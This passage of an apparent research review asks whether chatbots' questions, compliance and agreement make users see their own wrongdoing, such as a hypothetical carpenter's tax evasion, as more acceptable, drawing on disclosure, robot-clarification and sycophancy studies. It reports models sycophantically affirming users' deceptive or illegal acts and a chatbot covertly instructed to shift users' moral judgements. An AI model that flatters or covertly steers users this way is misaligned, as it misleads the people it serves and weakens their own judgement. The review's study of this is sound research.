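Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and used language models for support. One told ChatGPT things he had deliberately withheld from his therapist, because he knew it wouldn't judge him. He also asked it questions he considered very stupid. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, heard similar accounts from 18 users in the US. "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot," one of them said, adding that they felt judged by real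 people even when those people weren't judging.

Embarrassment in front of strangers seems to have a similar effect. Sharmin and Afrin (2026), in *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy*, surveyed 109 South Asian mothers. When asked whether they avoided asking questions in Facebook parenting groups for fear of "mom-shaming" and preferred a language model, 41.3% said yes and another 22.9% said maybe. The question combined the avoidance, the fear and the preference, so a mother who disliked Facebook for some other reason had no clear way to answer it.

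These people were mostly comparing chatbots with therapists, friends and Facebook groups. The students in the 2018 study fit that pattern, since they too admitted more to a chatbot than to a man across a table. Schuetzler and colleagues' other result, which seems to conflict with these accounts, came from comparing one chatbot with another. Both results can hold, because a chatbot can feel less judgmental than a therapist and still feel more judgmental than a blank form.

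Another difference is that the scripted chatbot questioned the students, whereas the carpenter would be asking the questions. An interviewer may seem more interested in a person's character than an assistant does.

Both interview studies recruited people who already used language models for support, and anyone who had felt judged by a chatbot would probably have stopped using one. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a medical condition and consulting a chatbot about it. Participants were very slightly less keen on the chatbot for conditions that are hard to talk about (2.75 against 2.83 on a five-point scale), and no more willing to share personal information. They should have been keener if freedom from judgement were a strong attraction for most people. Their willingness to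 share was low in any case, at 2.61 on average. Imagined scenarios are a weak guide to what people do, but the result suggests that the relief described in the interviews is limited to a particular group of users.

All these studies also concern subjects people find embarrassing, like loneliness or illness, and hardly any concern things people believe to be wrong. A man who is shy about his sexual anxiety hasn't wronged anyone. The carpenter's shame would have a different source, and she might find it harder to put aside.

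### Compared with a search engine

The comparison with therapists leaves the main question open, because a search engine doesn't judge people either. The only direct comparison of perceived anonymity is an old one. In *An artificially intelligent chat agent that answers adolescents' questions* (2011), Crutzen, Peters and colleagues studied Bzz, a Dutch chatbot that answered questions about sex, drugs and alcohol. The 929 adolescents in the sample, whose average age was 15, used Bzz and rated it favorably against search engines and telephone information lines. Zarouali, Araujo and colleagues, in *Comparing chatbots and online surveys for (longitudinal) data collection*, note that users thought it more anonymous than either.

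According to Quartz, the teenagers considered Bzz more confidential because no human was involved and because it left no evidence in a search history. The first reason applies equally to a search engine. The second was about a parent looking through the family computer, and it no longer favours the chatbot because ChatGPT normally keeps a list of past conversations that anyone with the unlocked phone can read. The teenagers had also tried Bzz but were comparing it with other services from memory, and nobody had assigned them to ask the same question in both places.

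In Zarouali and colleagues' own experiment, by contrast, people rated a chatbot as less secure than a web survey, as well as less enjoyable and less useful. For two weeks, 304 Dutch users answered daily questions about the news, either in the web survey or through the chatbot in a messaging app. The comparison was with a survey rather than a search engine, and news habits aren't very sensitive, but a conversational format evidently doesn't make people feel safe by itself.

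There is no good evidence that people feel less judged by a current chatbot than by a search box. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees said he now asks ChatGPT before Google, but he seemed to attribute this to convenience and habit, not embarrassment.

### Why admitting more doesn't mean minding less

Suppose that the carpenter does ask the chatbot something that she would never ask her friend. A rough model shows how that can happen without any change in how wrong it seems to her. Say that she asks when

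*v* > *s* + *f* + *w*,

where *v* is what the answer is worth to her, *s* is her shame at being seen to ask, *f* is her fear of the consequences, and *w* is her discomfort at doing something she considers wrong. Let the answer be worth 5. With her friend, *s* is 3, *f* is 1 and *w* is 2, which makes 6, so she keeps quiet. With the chatbot, *s* falls to 1 and the total to 4, so she asks. Her view of tax evasion, *w*, hasn't moved. A researcher who counts requests learns only that the total fell below 5, and can't tell which part of it changed.

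Schuetzler and colleagues mention the confessional booth, which hides the listener's face to encourage candour. People confess things there because they think them wrong, so their openness is not a sign of indifference.

Gratch and colleagues' questionnaire measured impression management and self-deception, meaning a flattering picture of themselves that people believe. Participants who thought they were talking to software scored 66.7 on self-deception and the others 68.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers hadn't expected a difference, reasoning that anonymity should make people more honest with others but not necessarily with themselves. A self-deception scale doesn't measure perceived wrongness, and a missing effect in a sample this size proves little. But the result fits the idea that removing the listener changes what people show more than what they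 think. Maréchal and colleagues' coin-toss experiments fit it too, since the researchers' preferred explanation for the extra honesty towards a person was concern for one's image.

Gale Lucas, who led the journal version of the study, told USC Today that people will admit some things anonymously that they would withhold face to face. The experiments on disclosure don't support a stronger claim than this one about what people will admit.

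### Who else can read the conversation

People can feel free of judgement even when many others could, in principle, read what they write. The participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study who felt no shame with the chatbot also said that anybody who logged into their accounts would find all their deepest fears and insecurities.

According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), the Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, and the true number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. Police often don't need the company's help, because they can read the chats on a person's phone. A defence lawyer in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) says that most people agree to a phone search when police ask, although in general they could insist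 on a warrant. Chatbot conversations also lack the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer have. When an executive under investigation for fraud tried to keep his exchanges with Claude out of the case, the judge refused, because Claude is not a lawyer and his lawyers hadn't asked him to consult it.

Companies can also report users to the police on their own initiative. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) state that the company monitors and enforces its rules. Its software flags possible danger for human review, and OpenAI says it may report a user if the reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." OpenAI long declined to say how many reports it makes, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the company's figure of more than 200 referrals in one quarter, without a breakdown. A fuller Community Safety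 Report is due in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The consultant Brinsa writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic has made at least two such reports, and complains that it has published no threshold for them.

None of this reporting is aimed at someone like the carpenter, because leaving $6,000 off a tax return puts nobody in imminent danger. She has more to fear from a subpoena or a search of her phone, and using a search engine exposes her to both as well. But a chatbot's record would contain her full sentences, which leave her less deniability than keywords would.

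Some users clearly don't give much thought to what happens to their chats. One person whose chats ended up in court had been worried about a deleted email and asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve it, which created a new record. Vecchione and colleagues found that their 18 participants varied a lot in how much they knew about the handling of their data, and that those who knew more were not reliably more worried or more careful. One reasoned that if companies were going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit from it. The sample is too small to show how common either attitude is. The participants were also using chatbots for emotional support, often for want of anything better, and someone planning a fraud has more reason to be careful.

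If the carpenter learned that her chats could become evidence, she might word the question more vaguely, delete the conversation, or not ask. She could do any of this out of caution, without thinking any worse of tax evasion. Similarly, *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) discusses soldiers who hold back psychological symptoms because their answers go into their records. They are protecting their careers, and presumably few of them consider nightmares immoral.

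*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of a record by varying what a chatbot told people about its memory. The chatbot introduced itself to some of the 127 participants as a friendly stranger who would forget the conversation, and to the others as a companion who would remember it. Everyone had one session about loneliness and one about hobbies, a day apart. When loneliness came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger, at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale against 5.2 for the companion. When hobbies came first, the difference in comfort disappeared and people enjoyed the companion more. Both groups rated their own honesty equally high, at around 6.5 out of 7, which left little room for either framing to raise it.

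The promise to forget therefore helped only when the chatbot asked something personal before people had got used to it. The word "stranger" may have helped as much as the promise did, since the two were presented together. The promise was also not quite true, because the researchers logged every conversation, though they didn't read them. Participants couldn't check what happened to their conversations, and neither can ChatGPT's users.

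Cox and colleagues didn't ask about wrongdoing, so whether knowing about a record changes anyone's moral judgement remains untested. A user who had thought of a plan as a prank might see it differently after reading that the company reports certain conversations to the police, because the notice is a sign that somebody takes the matter seriously. Caution could also have the opposite effect. If the carpenter makes her question vaguer to protect herself from an auditor, she can also more easily deny to herself what she is asking, and may find the vaguer question easier to live with than the plain one.

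## How a clarifying question or a helpful reply can imply permission

When the carpenter asks about leaving out the $6,000, the chatbot asks whether any of the jobs were for businesses that might have reported paying her. That question would be pointless unless the chatbot meant to help, so she could easily conclude that it sees nothing wrong with her plan, even though it hasn't said so. The most direct experiments on this kind of implied permission used robots.

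### From a question to permission

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people find more in a remark than its words contain. In his account, people in a conversation assume that the other side is cooperating, which includes keeping to what is relevant and asking for no more information than the conversation needs. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, apply this to a robot that someone has told to punch "the student". The robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" A listener could reason as follows:

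1. A cooperative speaker asks only for information that matters to what happens next.
2. If the robot were going to refuse in either case, it wouldn't matter which student the person meant.
3. So the robot must be willing to punch at least one of them.

If the robot then refuses to punch Alice, the listener can still think it would punch Bob.

Grice's account doesn't explain why a robot's apparent willingness to break a norm would suggest to a listener that breaking it is permissible. The listener could instead decide that somebody has built a bad robot. Jackson and Williams argue that people treat talking robots as moral agents and sometimes as members of their own group. If so, a robot that seems willing to break a norm could weaken the norm much as a willing colleague would.

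When a chatbot simply helps the carpenter, she doesn't have to infer that it is willing, but what the help implies depends on what she asked. If she asks how auditors discover unreported cash, an answer implies only that the information is fit to share. If she asks how to leave the cash off her return and the chatbot lists the steps, it treats her plan as settled.

How much the carpenter can conclude from the lack of an objection depends on how likely an objection was. Suppose she believes that a chatbot objects to 80% of wrong requests and, by mistake, to 5% of acceptable ones. It then raises no objection to 20% of wrong requests and 95% of acceptable ones, so silence is 4.75 times as likely if her request is acceptable. A search engine returns links for almost anything, so the ratio is close to 1 and she learns almost nothing from getting them. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*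 (Zappavigna, 2025) examines how chatbots express moral values when they refuse. Users who have met such refusals know that an objection was possible. If the carpenter thought that the chatbot caught 95% of wrong requests and still objected to 5% of acceptable ones, the ratio would rise to 19, so a more cautious chatbot's help would look even more like approval.

People also have less reason to treat a page of links as the search engine's own answer, because other people wrote the linked pages. In studies described in a press release from the Society for Consumer Psychology, people generally assumed that silent members of a group agreed with them, but they drew markedly different conclusions about people who were absent from the conversation. A search engine is more like an absent person, but the studies were about people, and nobody seems to have tested the comparison with software.

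The carpenter's conclusion may not be justified. In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey (2018) rejects the leading philosophical account of what we can infer from silence, because that account describes an ideal conversation and overlooks people's real circumstances. A chatbot may also raise no objection for reasons other than approval, such as failing to notice the problem. But the carpenter's judgement could change even if her inference is unjustified.

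### Robots that ask which one

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) asked 47 people in the US to read about a robot with some basic ethical training and two computers in front of it, described as important laboratory equipment. On seven-point scales, participants rated whether it would be morally permissible for the robot to destroy one of the computers, whether the robot would think so, and whether it would obey an order to do it. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one, and answered the same questions again.

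All three ratings rose. Participants' rating of what the robot thought of the act went from 3.1 to 4.6, and their rating of whether it would obey went from 4.1 to 5.2. Their own view of the act went from 2.4 to 3.8, just below the midpoint, so the average participant moved from thinking the act wrong to being roughly undecided.

Williams and colleagues reported the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a ratio, like the carpenter's 4.75, of how likely the data are under one hypothesis to how likely they are under another. Here the first hypothesis was that ratings rose, and the second was that they stayed level or fell. For the two measures of misread intentions, the Bayes factors were 1319 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 1099 for the obedience they expected from it. The Bayes factor for participants' own view, the measure of weakened norms, was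 1069.

By convention, researchers call a Bayes factor above 100 extreme evidence. Given a Bayes factor of 1069, someone who had put the odds at 100 to 1 against a rise in participants' own ratings should now put them at about 11 to 1 in favour. But a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large the rise was or what caused it.

The cause was unclear because all the participants had imagined the same exchange. Being asked the same questions twice may have made them think their answers should change. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 imagined ordering the robot to destroy a computer and 29 imagined ordering it to inspect one. In both cases, the robot asked which computer they meant. Ratings of how permissible it would be to destroy a computer rose more in the first group.

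Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, then replaced the text with videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. The 58 participants first saw Pepper tell a person in a laboratory that a colleague's experiment had been running all night on one of the computers. The person then asked Pepper to inspect "the computer" in the video shown to half the participants, and to knock it over in the video shown to the other half. Pepper again asked which one. Ratings of how permissible it is to knock over a computer rose by about one standard deviation more in the second group, a large effect, both for participants' own views and for the views they attributed to the robot.

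Jackson and Williams acknowledge that, because only one group heard a destructive command, the command alone may have raised the ratings. In the video, someone who apparently works in the laboratory calmly asks for a computer to be knocked over, and viewers might assume there is a good reason. This explanation fits the text experiments less well because participants imagined giving the command themselves rather than hearing it from someone who worked there, though they could still have invented a reason for it.

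Participants may also have come to believe that the computers weren't so important, while still thinking it wrong to destroy important equipment. The carpenter is less able to reinterpret her request this way, since she already knows that tax evasion is illegal, but she might decide that $6,000 is too little for anyone to care about.

### Checking before asking

The imagined and filmed robots asked their questions because such software usually requests clarification as soon as it finds that a word could refer to more than one thing, before it runs any moral check. A robot can therefore ask whom to punch even if it would never punch anyone.

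Jackson and Williams reversed the order in a robot control system called DIARC. Their algorithm lists every possible reading of a command and simulates each one in a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge of the world. It rejects any reading that would involve a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or require something the robot can't do. The reply then depends on how many readings are left:

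- If there are several, the robot asks which of those the person meant and leaves out the rest.
- If there is one, the robot announces that it is assuming this reading and acts on it.
- If there are none, the robot explains why it can't carry out any of them.

In a demonstration, researchers told a simulated robot to get "the vase" when there were two, one plastic and one fragile, and it was forbidden to fetch the fragile one. The robot said it assumed they meant the plastic vase and explained why it couldn't get the other. When they told it to destroy "the notebook" and there were two, it explained that it could destroy neither. The method becomes unwieldy with commands as vague as "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of readings.

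To test the remedy, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, a person arrives at an empty office, decides they deserve a bonus for working alone, and tells the robot Pepper to steal the cash box. Under the old system, Pepper asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. Under the new one, it says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. Participants who saw the new version judged the theft less permissible and were much more inclined to think the robot would object to it. They also rated the robot as more intelligent (Bayes factor 798) and its reply as more appropriate (Bayes factor 7691).

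| Experiment | What differed | Bayes factor for the robot's supposed view | Bayes factor for people's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 47 people | Ratings before and after the robot's question | 1319 | 1069 |
| Text with a control group, 60 people | An order to destroy or to inspect | 9398 | 107 |
| Laboratory video, 58 people | A request to knock over or to inspect | 331 | 310 |
| Cash-box video, 80 people | A question or a refusal | 12,924 | 18.7 |

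Everyone in the cash-box experiment heard the same command, which removes the problem with the command. But the experiment compares a question with a refusal, without a neutral reply or a rating beforehand, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal may have strengthened it. The Bayes factor of 18.7 for people's own view is still strong evidence of a difference, but it is by far the smallest of the four.

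The video with the question also stopped early. If it had continued, the person would have picked a box and the robot would have refused to steal it. Jackson and Williams expect this refusal would have narrowed the difference without removing it, but they didn't test that.

### From robots to chatbots

None of the participants in these experiments made a request of their own. In the videos they watched someone else give the command, partly because, as Jackson and Williams explain, making people ask for something they believed immoral would have been unethical. In the text versions they imagined giving the command themselves, which is closer to the carpenter's position, but they had nothing to gain from a broken computer. Participants also judged whether the robot's act would be permissible, which is not quite the same as judging how wrong it was to request it.

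Jackson and Williams compared people who had watched someone give the command with people who had imagined giving it, and found no sign that the robot's question affected the two groups differently. The Bayes factor for a difference was 0.3, so the data fitted "no difference" about three times better. They tentatively suggest that onlookers are as easily influenced as people who talk to the robot themselves, but the evidence for this is weak because nobody in either group talked to a robot.

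They also leave open whether software without a body, such as Apple's assistant Siri, would have the same effect. They expect robots to influence people's morals more than other technologies do, so a chatbot's question might have a weaker effect. But current chatbots are far more fluent than these robots, and users may think a chatbot better understands what they are asking.

Chatbots also seem to ask few clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions, although most could often recognise ambiguity when asked to look for it. Those models are now old and the questions had no moral stakes, so current assistants may respond differently to a dubious request. Still, the carpenter will probably get an immediate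 answer, and none of the robot experiments tested what people infer from one.

A version of the remedy exists for language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions for a model to refuse clearly harmful requests without asking for unnecessary clarification, and to ask only when the answer would affect what is safe. But the original remedy is harder to apply to information than to physical acts. A robot that fetches the plastic vase leaves the fragile one alone. The carpenter, however, might ask vaguely what to do about her cash income. If the chatbot assumes she wants to declare it and explains which payments clients have to report, she also learns which ones they don't. She can then use the answer to cheat and keep her deniability, because she never asked how.

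No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a language model's compliance, question or silence changes how acceptable users find their own request. The closest is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which gave 480 people neutral questions with an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious. For example, a participant might ask which documents prove someone's identity, either as a notary or as a would-be identity thief. The prewritten replies ranged from a flat refusal to full help, and participants rated how ethically appropriate each reply was.

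The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the motive accounted for 0.04%. On a seven-point scale, flat refusals scored 2.4 points lower than full help. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour shapes users' ethical judgements. But participants were rating the reply, so a different reply could get a different rating even if their view of the request stayed the same. They were also role-playing, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. The survey did ask whether the chatbot should have complied, which is closer to a measure of permission, but the main analysis used the answers to predict the other ratings.

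Discussing a moral scenario with a chatbot doesn't seem to be enough to make people more lenient, since the control conversations in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* didn't change participants' ratings. But those participants weren't asking for help with anything wrong, so the control chatbot had no such request to grant or refuse.

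## Advice and agreement over several turns

A chatbot can also openly take the carpenter's side. If she explains that her clients pay late and that bigger firms get away with far more, it might reply that her frustration is understandable and that $6,000 is a small sum. She then no longer has to infer permission from the lack of an objection.

Early research on sycophancy mostly looked at agreement with false statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

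### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three collections of text in which people described things they had done or were thinking of doing. For each collection they calculated an action endorsement rate,

*e* = *a* / (*a* + *d*),

where *a* is the number of replies that explicitly affirm what the person did and *d* is the number that explicitly don't. The rate leaves out replies that take no clear side.

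| Material | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong | 0%, because the researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's best-known finding, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, comes from the first row. The figure is actually a gap of 48 or 49 percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports the figure as a chatbot being 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user, which would put the models at about 58%.

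The gap looks different if the unclear replies count too. In a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 57% to 86% of replies to requests for advice took no clear side, depending on the model. GPT-4o openly affirmed the user in 19% of all its replies, not much more than the human advisers' 12%. But the humans openly disapproved in 19% of their replies, and the models in only about 2% to 7%. The models differed from the humans mainly in how rarely they objected. These shares are rougher than the endorsement rate, because human raters often disagreed about which replies were neutral.

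A model's agreement can be hard to spot. Stanford (2026) describes a user who asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model never told him he was right, but it called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

The statements in the third row are the closest to the carpenter's request. One person wondered about claiming to have sent documents they hadn't sent. Another had thought of copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Among replies that took a side, Gemini affirmed the user in 25% and DeepSeek in 71%. GPT-5 took a side in only 8% of its replies. Nobody collected human replies to these statements, so we can't tell from them whether models are more lenient than people about lawbreaking. The researchers ran the models between March and August 2025, and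 all are now several generations old.

### Eight rounds about a real conflict

Three experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested how agreement affects people. In the one most relevant to the carpenter, 800 people described a real conflict over something they had done, then discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. To recruit them, the researchers described four minor conflicts, such as going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner or leaving a sibling out of a party, and asked people whether they had experienced anything "very similar". About half hadn't and were excluded.

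The chatbot was always GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions also had instructions to stay polite and empathic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

Afterwards, participants rated how right or wrong their behaviour had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about their willingness to repair the relationship by apologising, making things better and changing something about themselves. The first rating is very close to perceived wrongness and concerns the participants' own behaviour, though not a request they had made.

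The other two experiments used written dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster, read one reply that either agreed or disagreed with them, and answered the same questions. The table shows how ratings after an agreeing reply differed from ratings after a disagreeing one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
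|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Written dilemma, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Participants in the written experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. After a disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

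The 25% for the live chat is the difference between two average ratings, expressed as a percentage of the lower one. It doesn't mean that a quarter more people thought they were right, or that each person became a quarter more certain. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had talked to the disagreeing chatbot rated themselves at about 4.2 on average, just above the midpoint, and people who had talked to the agreeing one at about 5.2, a difference of 1.04 points. If the researchers had numbered the same scale from 0 to 6, the averages would have been 3.2 and 4.2, and the same difference would have been 33%, so the difference in points is a better guide than the percentage. Judging from the confidence intervals, the live chat's effect was about 0.6 of a standard deviation on feeling in the right and about a quarter of one on willingness to repair, which are conventionally considered medium and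 small effects.

A bigger problem with "more convinced" is that nobody rated their behaviour before the chat. The agreeing chatbot may have raised people's ratings by a point from 4.2, or the disagreeing chatbot may have lowered them from 5.2. The experiment shows that the two conversations left people with different judgements, but not which conversation changed them.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't include a neutral chatbot, which would have helped. They explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval, which fits the idea of implied permission. A group that had no conversation would have avoided this problem.

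The agreeing chatbot was realistic for its time. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users about as often as the agreeing chatbot did. The disagreeing chatbot was unusual, so we may learn more from the experiment about the effects a chatbot could have by objecting than about the effects it has by agreeing.

One possible reason for the difference is that the agreeing chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disagreeing version did. The carpenter's plan has no obvious victim, so a chatbot that talks only about her late-paying clients would make it even easier to forget who pays for public services.

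People also rated the agreeing chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues worry that this gives companies little reason to make their models less agreeable. This preference could also add to the self-selection in usage logs, if people who want approval keep returning to whichever chatbot gives it.

### Tone and source

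If a chatbot's conversational manner makes it persuasive, a warm reply should have more influence than a neutral one. The first written experiment tested this by giving some participants a neutral reply ("You're not in the wrong") and others a warm one with the same content ("Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong"). The warm tone raised feelings of being in the right by 0.15 of a point, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.47. It didn't significantly strengthen the effect of agreement either. Tone may still have a small effect, but the effect of agreement was much larger, at about two points.

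The second written experiment kept the neutral wording and told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. An AI had written every reply. Participants who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it more highly. But the stated source had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a lower opinion of a chatbot's advice apparently doesn't protect people from its influence.

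*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but that both were equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas. A dissertation by Wolff reports four studies in which AI and human advice showed no meaningful difference in persuasiveness. People in those studies often revised a decision when the advice opposed it, whether they were told the advice came from an AI or a human.

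These results count against the idea that a reply changes moral judgement simply because it sounds human or comes from a machine. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the interface. Every participant in the written experiments read one block of prose that addressed their situation directly, rather than a page of links, and the researchers didn't vary the number of turns. Comparing the live chat with the written experiments doesn't show that eight rounds have less effect than one reply, because people in the live chat were judging their own past. They knew far more about it than about any imaginary family quarrel, which may have made their views harder to change.

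In the second written experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective, which suggests that people's beliefs about the adviser matter. If people think of chatbots as impartial, they could be more susceptible to flattery from a chatbot than from a friend, whose loyalty they can take into account. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than varying it experimentally, so some participants may have called the adviser objective because they liked the verdict.

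### The exchange in *Science*

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, along with a reply. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect, and describes sycophancy as a predictable result of training models on what users prefer. Meng's main objection is to the comparison with humans. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), which quotes both sides, reports Meng's argument that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent ordinary social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathic and be less pleasant to use.

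In their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use one chatbot as an adviser, an assistant, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral. A different baseline of paid online raters gave similar results. They leave open whether friends or relatives would be closer to the models or further from them. On empathy, they cite the experiment on tone, in which warmth didn't explain the effects.

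Meng's objection matters for the carpenter, who would otherwise ask a friend at dinner, not strangers on Reddit. The friend might be even more indulgent than the chatbot, or might be appalled. We therefore can't infer from the 39% figure whether people who move their questions from friends to chatbots will meet more agreement. The objection doesn't apply to the experiments, because they compared agreeing replies with disagreeing ones and didn't depend on how often humans agree. The lack of a neutral group is a more serious limitation for the question of perceived wrongness.

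### Movement in both directions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* collected ratings both before and after participants talked to a chatbot, which the live chat did not. Its 53 participants, in Hong Kong, judged eight mildly immoral acts, such as a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They then discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. Participants spoke and the chatbot answered in text. The experimenter didn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, so that participants wouldn't worry about being overheard.

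The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, raising points such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to put things right, and for strictness if it was below 5, raising points such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it had argued were too harsh fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of these people had also given ratings below 5. Those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and were 4.7 at the follow-up. The further change over the two weeks was small enough to be chance.

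For the other four scenarios, participants talked with a control chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, although the study's abstract says they discussed the scenarios themselves. The unchanged control ratings therefore show that people don't change their minds about an act just because they rate it twice with a chat in between, but not what happens when a chatbot discusses the act without trying to steer anyone.

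The starting ratings also determined which way the chatbot argued, which complicates the follow-up. Someone who gives an unusually harsh rating one day will tend to give a more ordinary one later, even without persuasion. This is regression to the mean, and here it would push ratings the same way as the chatbot did. It doesn't seem to explain the immediate change, because ratings of control scenarios that started at similar levels barely moved during the five minutes. Over the next two weeks, however, ratings of the harshly rated control scenarios fell significantly, while ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly the same, so the difference between them narrowed. The researchers interpret the stable ratings as lasting persuasion, but the evidence is better for an immediate effect than for a lasting one.

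Participants found the steering chatbot as convincing as the one that chatted about pets, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the steering. After the lenient conversations, participants judged the acts less immoral but didn't want to punish wrongdoers significantly less, so people can apparently come to see an act as less wrong without wanting a lighter punishment for it.

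### Advice without reasons

Krügel and colleagues found that people follow advice about as readily when it comes without reasons. This suggests that a chatbot's influence may not depend on arguments, even though a conversation gives it room to make them. In May 2023, the study's 1,269 participants considered the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill several people. Participants read a transcript of somebody else asking for advice, and only some transcripts gave a reason for the advice.

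The researchers had also told some participants that the advice came from a human moral adviser, and reasons made no more difference there. In a later version of the paper, *Justification optional*, they suggest that any advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the chatbot is distinctive because it always has advice to offer. In the later title, they also claim only that ChatGPT's advice "can still influence" judgements, whereas in the earlier one they claimed that it drives them.

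The lack of reasons is more worrying given the earlier experiment in *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), where most participants denied that ChatGPT's advice had affected them. The advice was highly inconsistent, and it influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. What someone ended up thinking could therefore depend on which answer the chatbot happened to give that day.

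People facing the footbridge dilemma have a moral reason for either choice, so they may be glad to have someone else settle it. The carpenter, however, already knows what the law requires and would like to be excused from it. A bare "that's fine" might excuse her as well as an argument would, but she has more reason to doubt it.

### How the stance of a reply could make the interface matter

People judge their own conduct differently depending on whether a chatbot agrees or disagrees with them, and a chatbot can also lead them to judge other people's conduct more strictly or more leniently. So the effect of dialogue on perceived wrongness varies, depending largely on which side the reply takes.

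The interface could still matter indirectly, by changing how often people meet agreement. Suppose that one adviser agrees with people in a share *p*₁ of cases and another in a share *p*₂, that both otherwise disagree, and that agreement leaves people feeling *d* points more in the right than disagreement does. The average difference between people who consult the first adviser and people who consult the second is then

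Δ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *d*.

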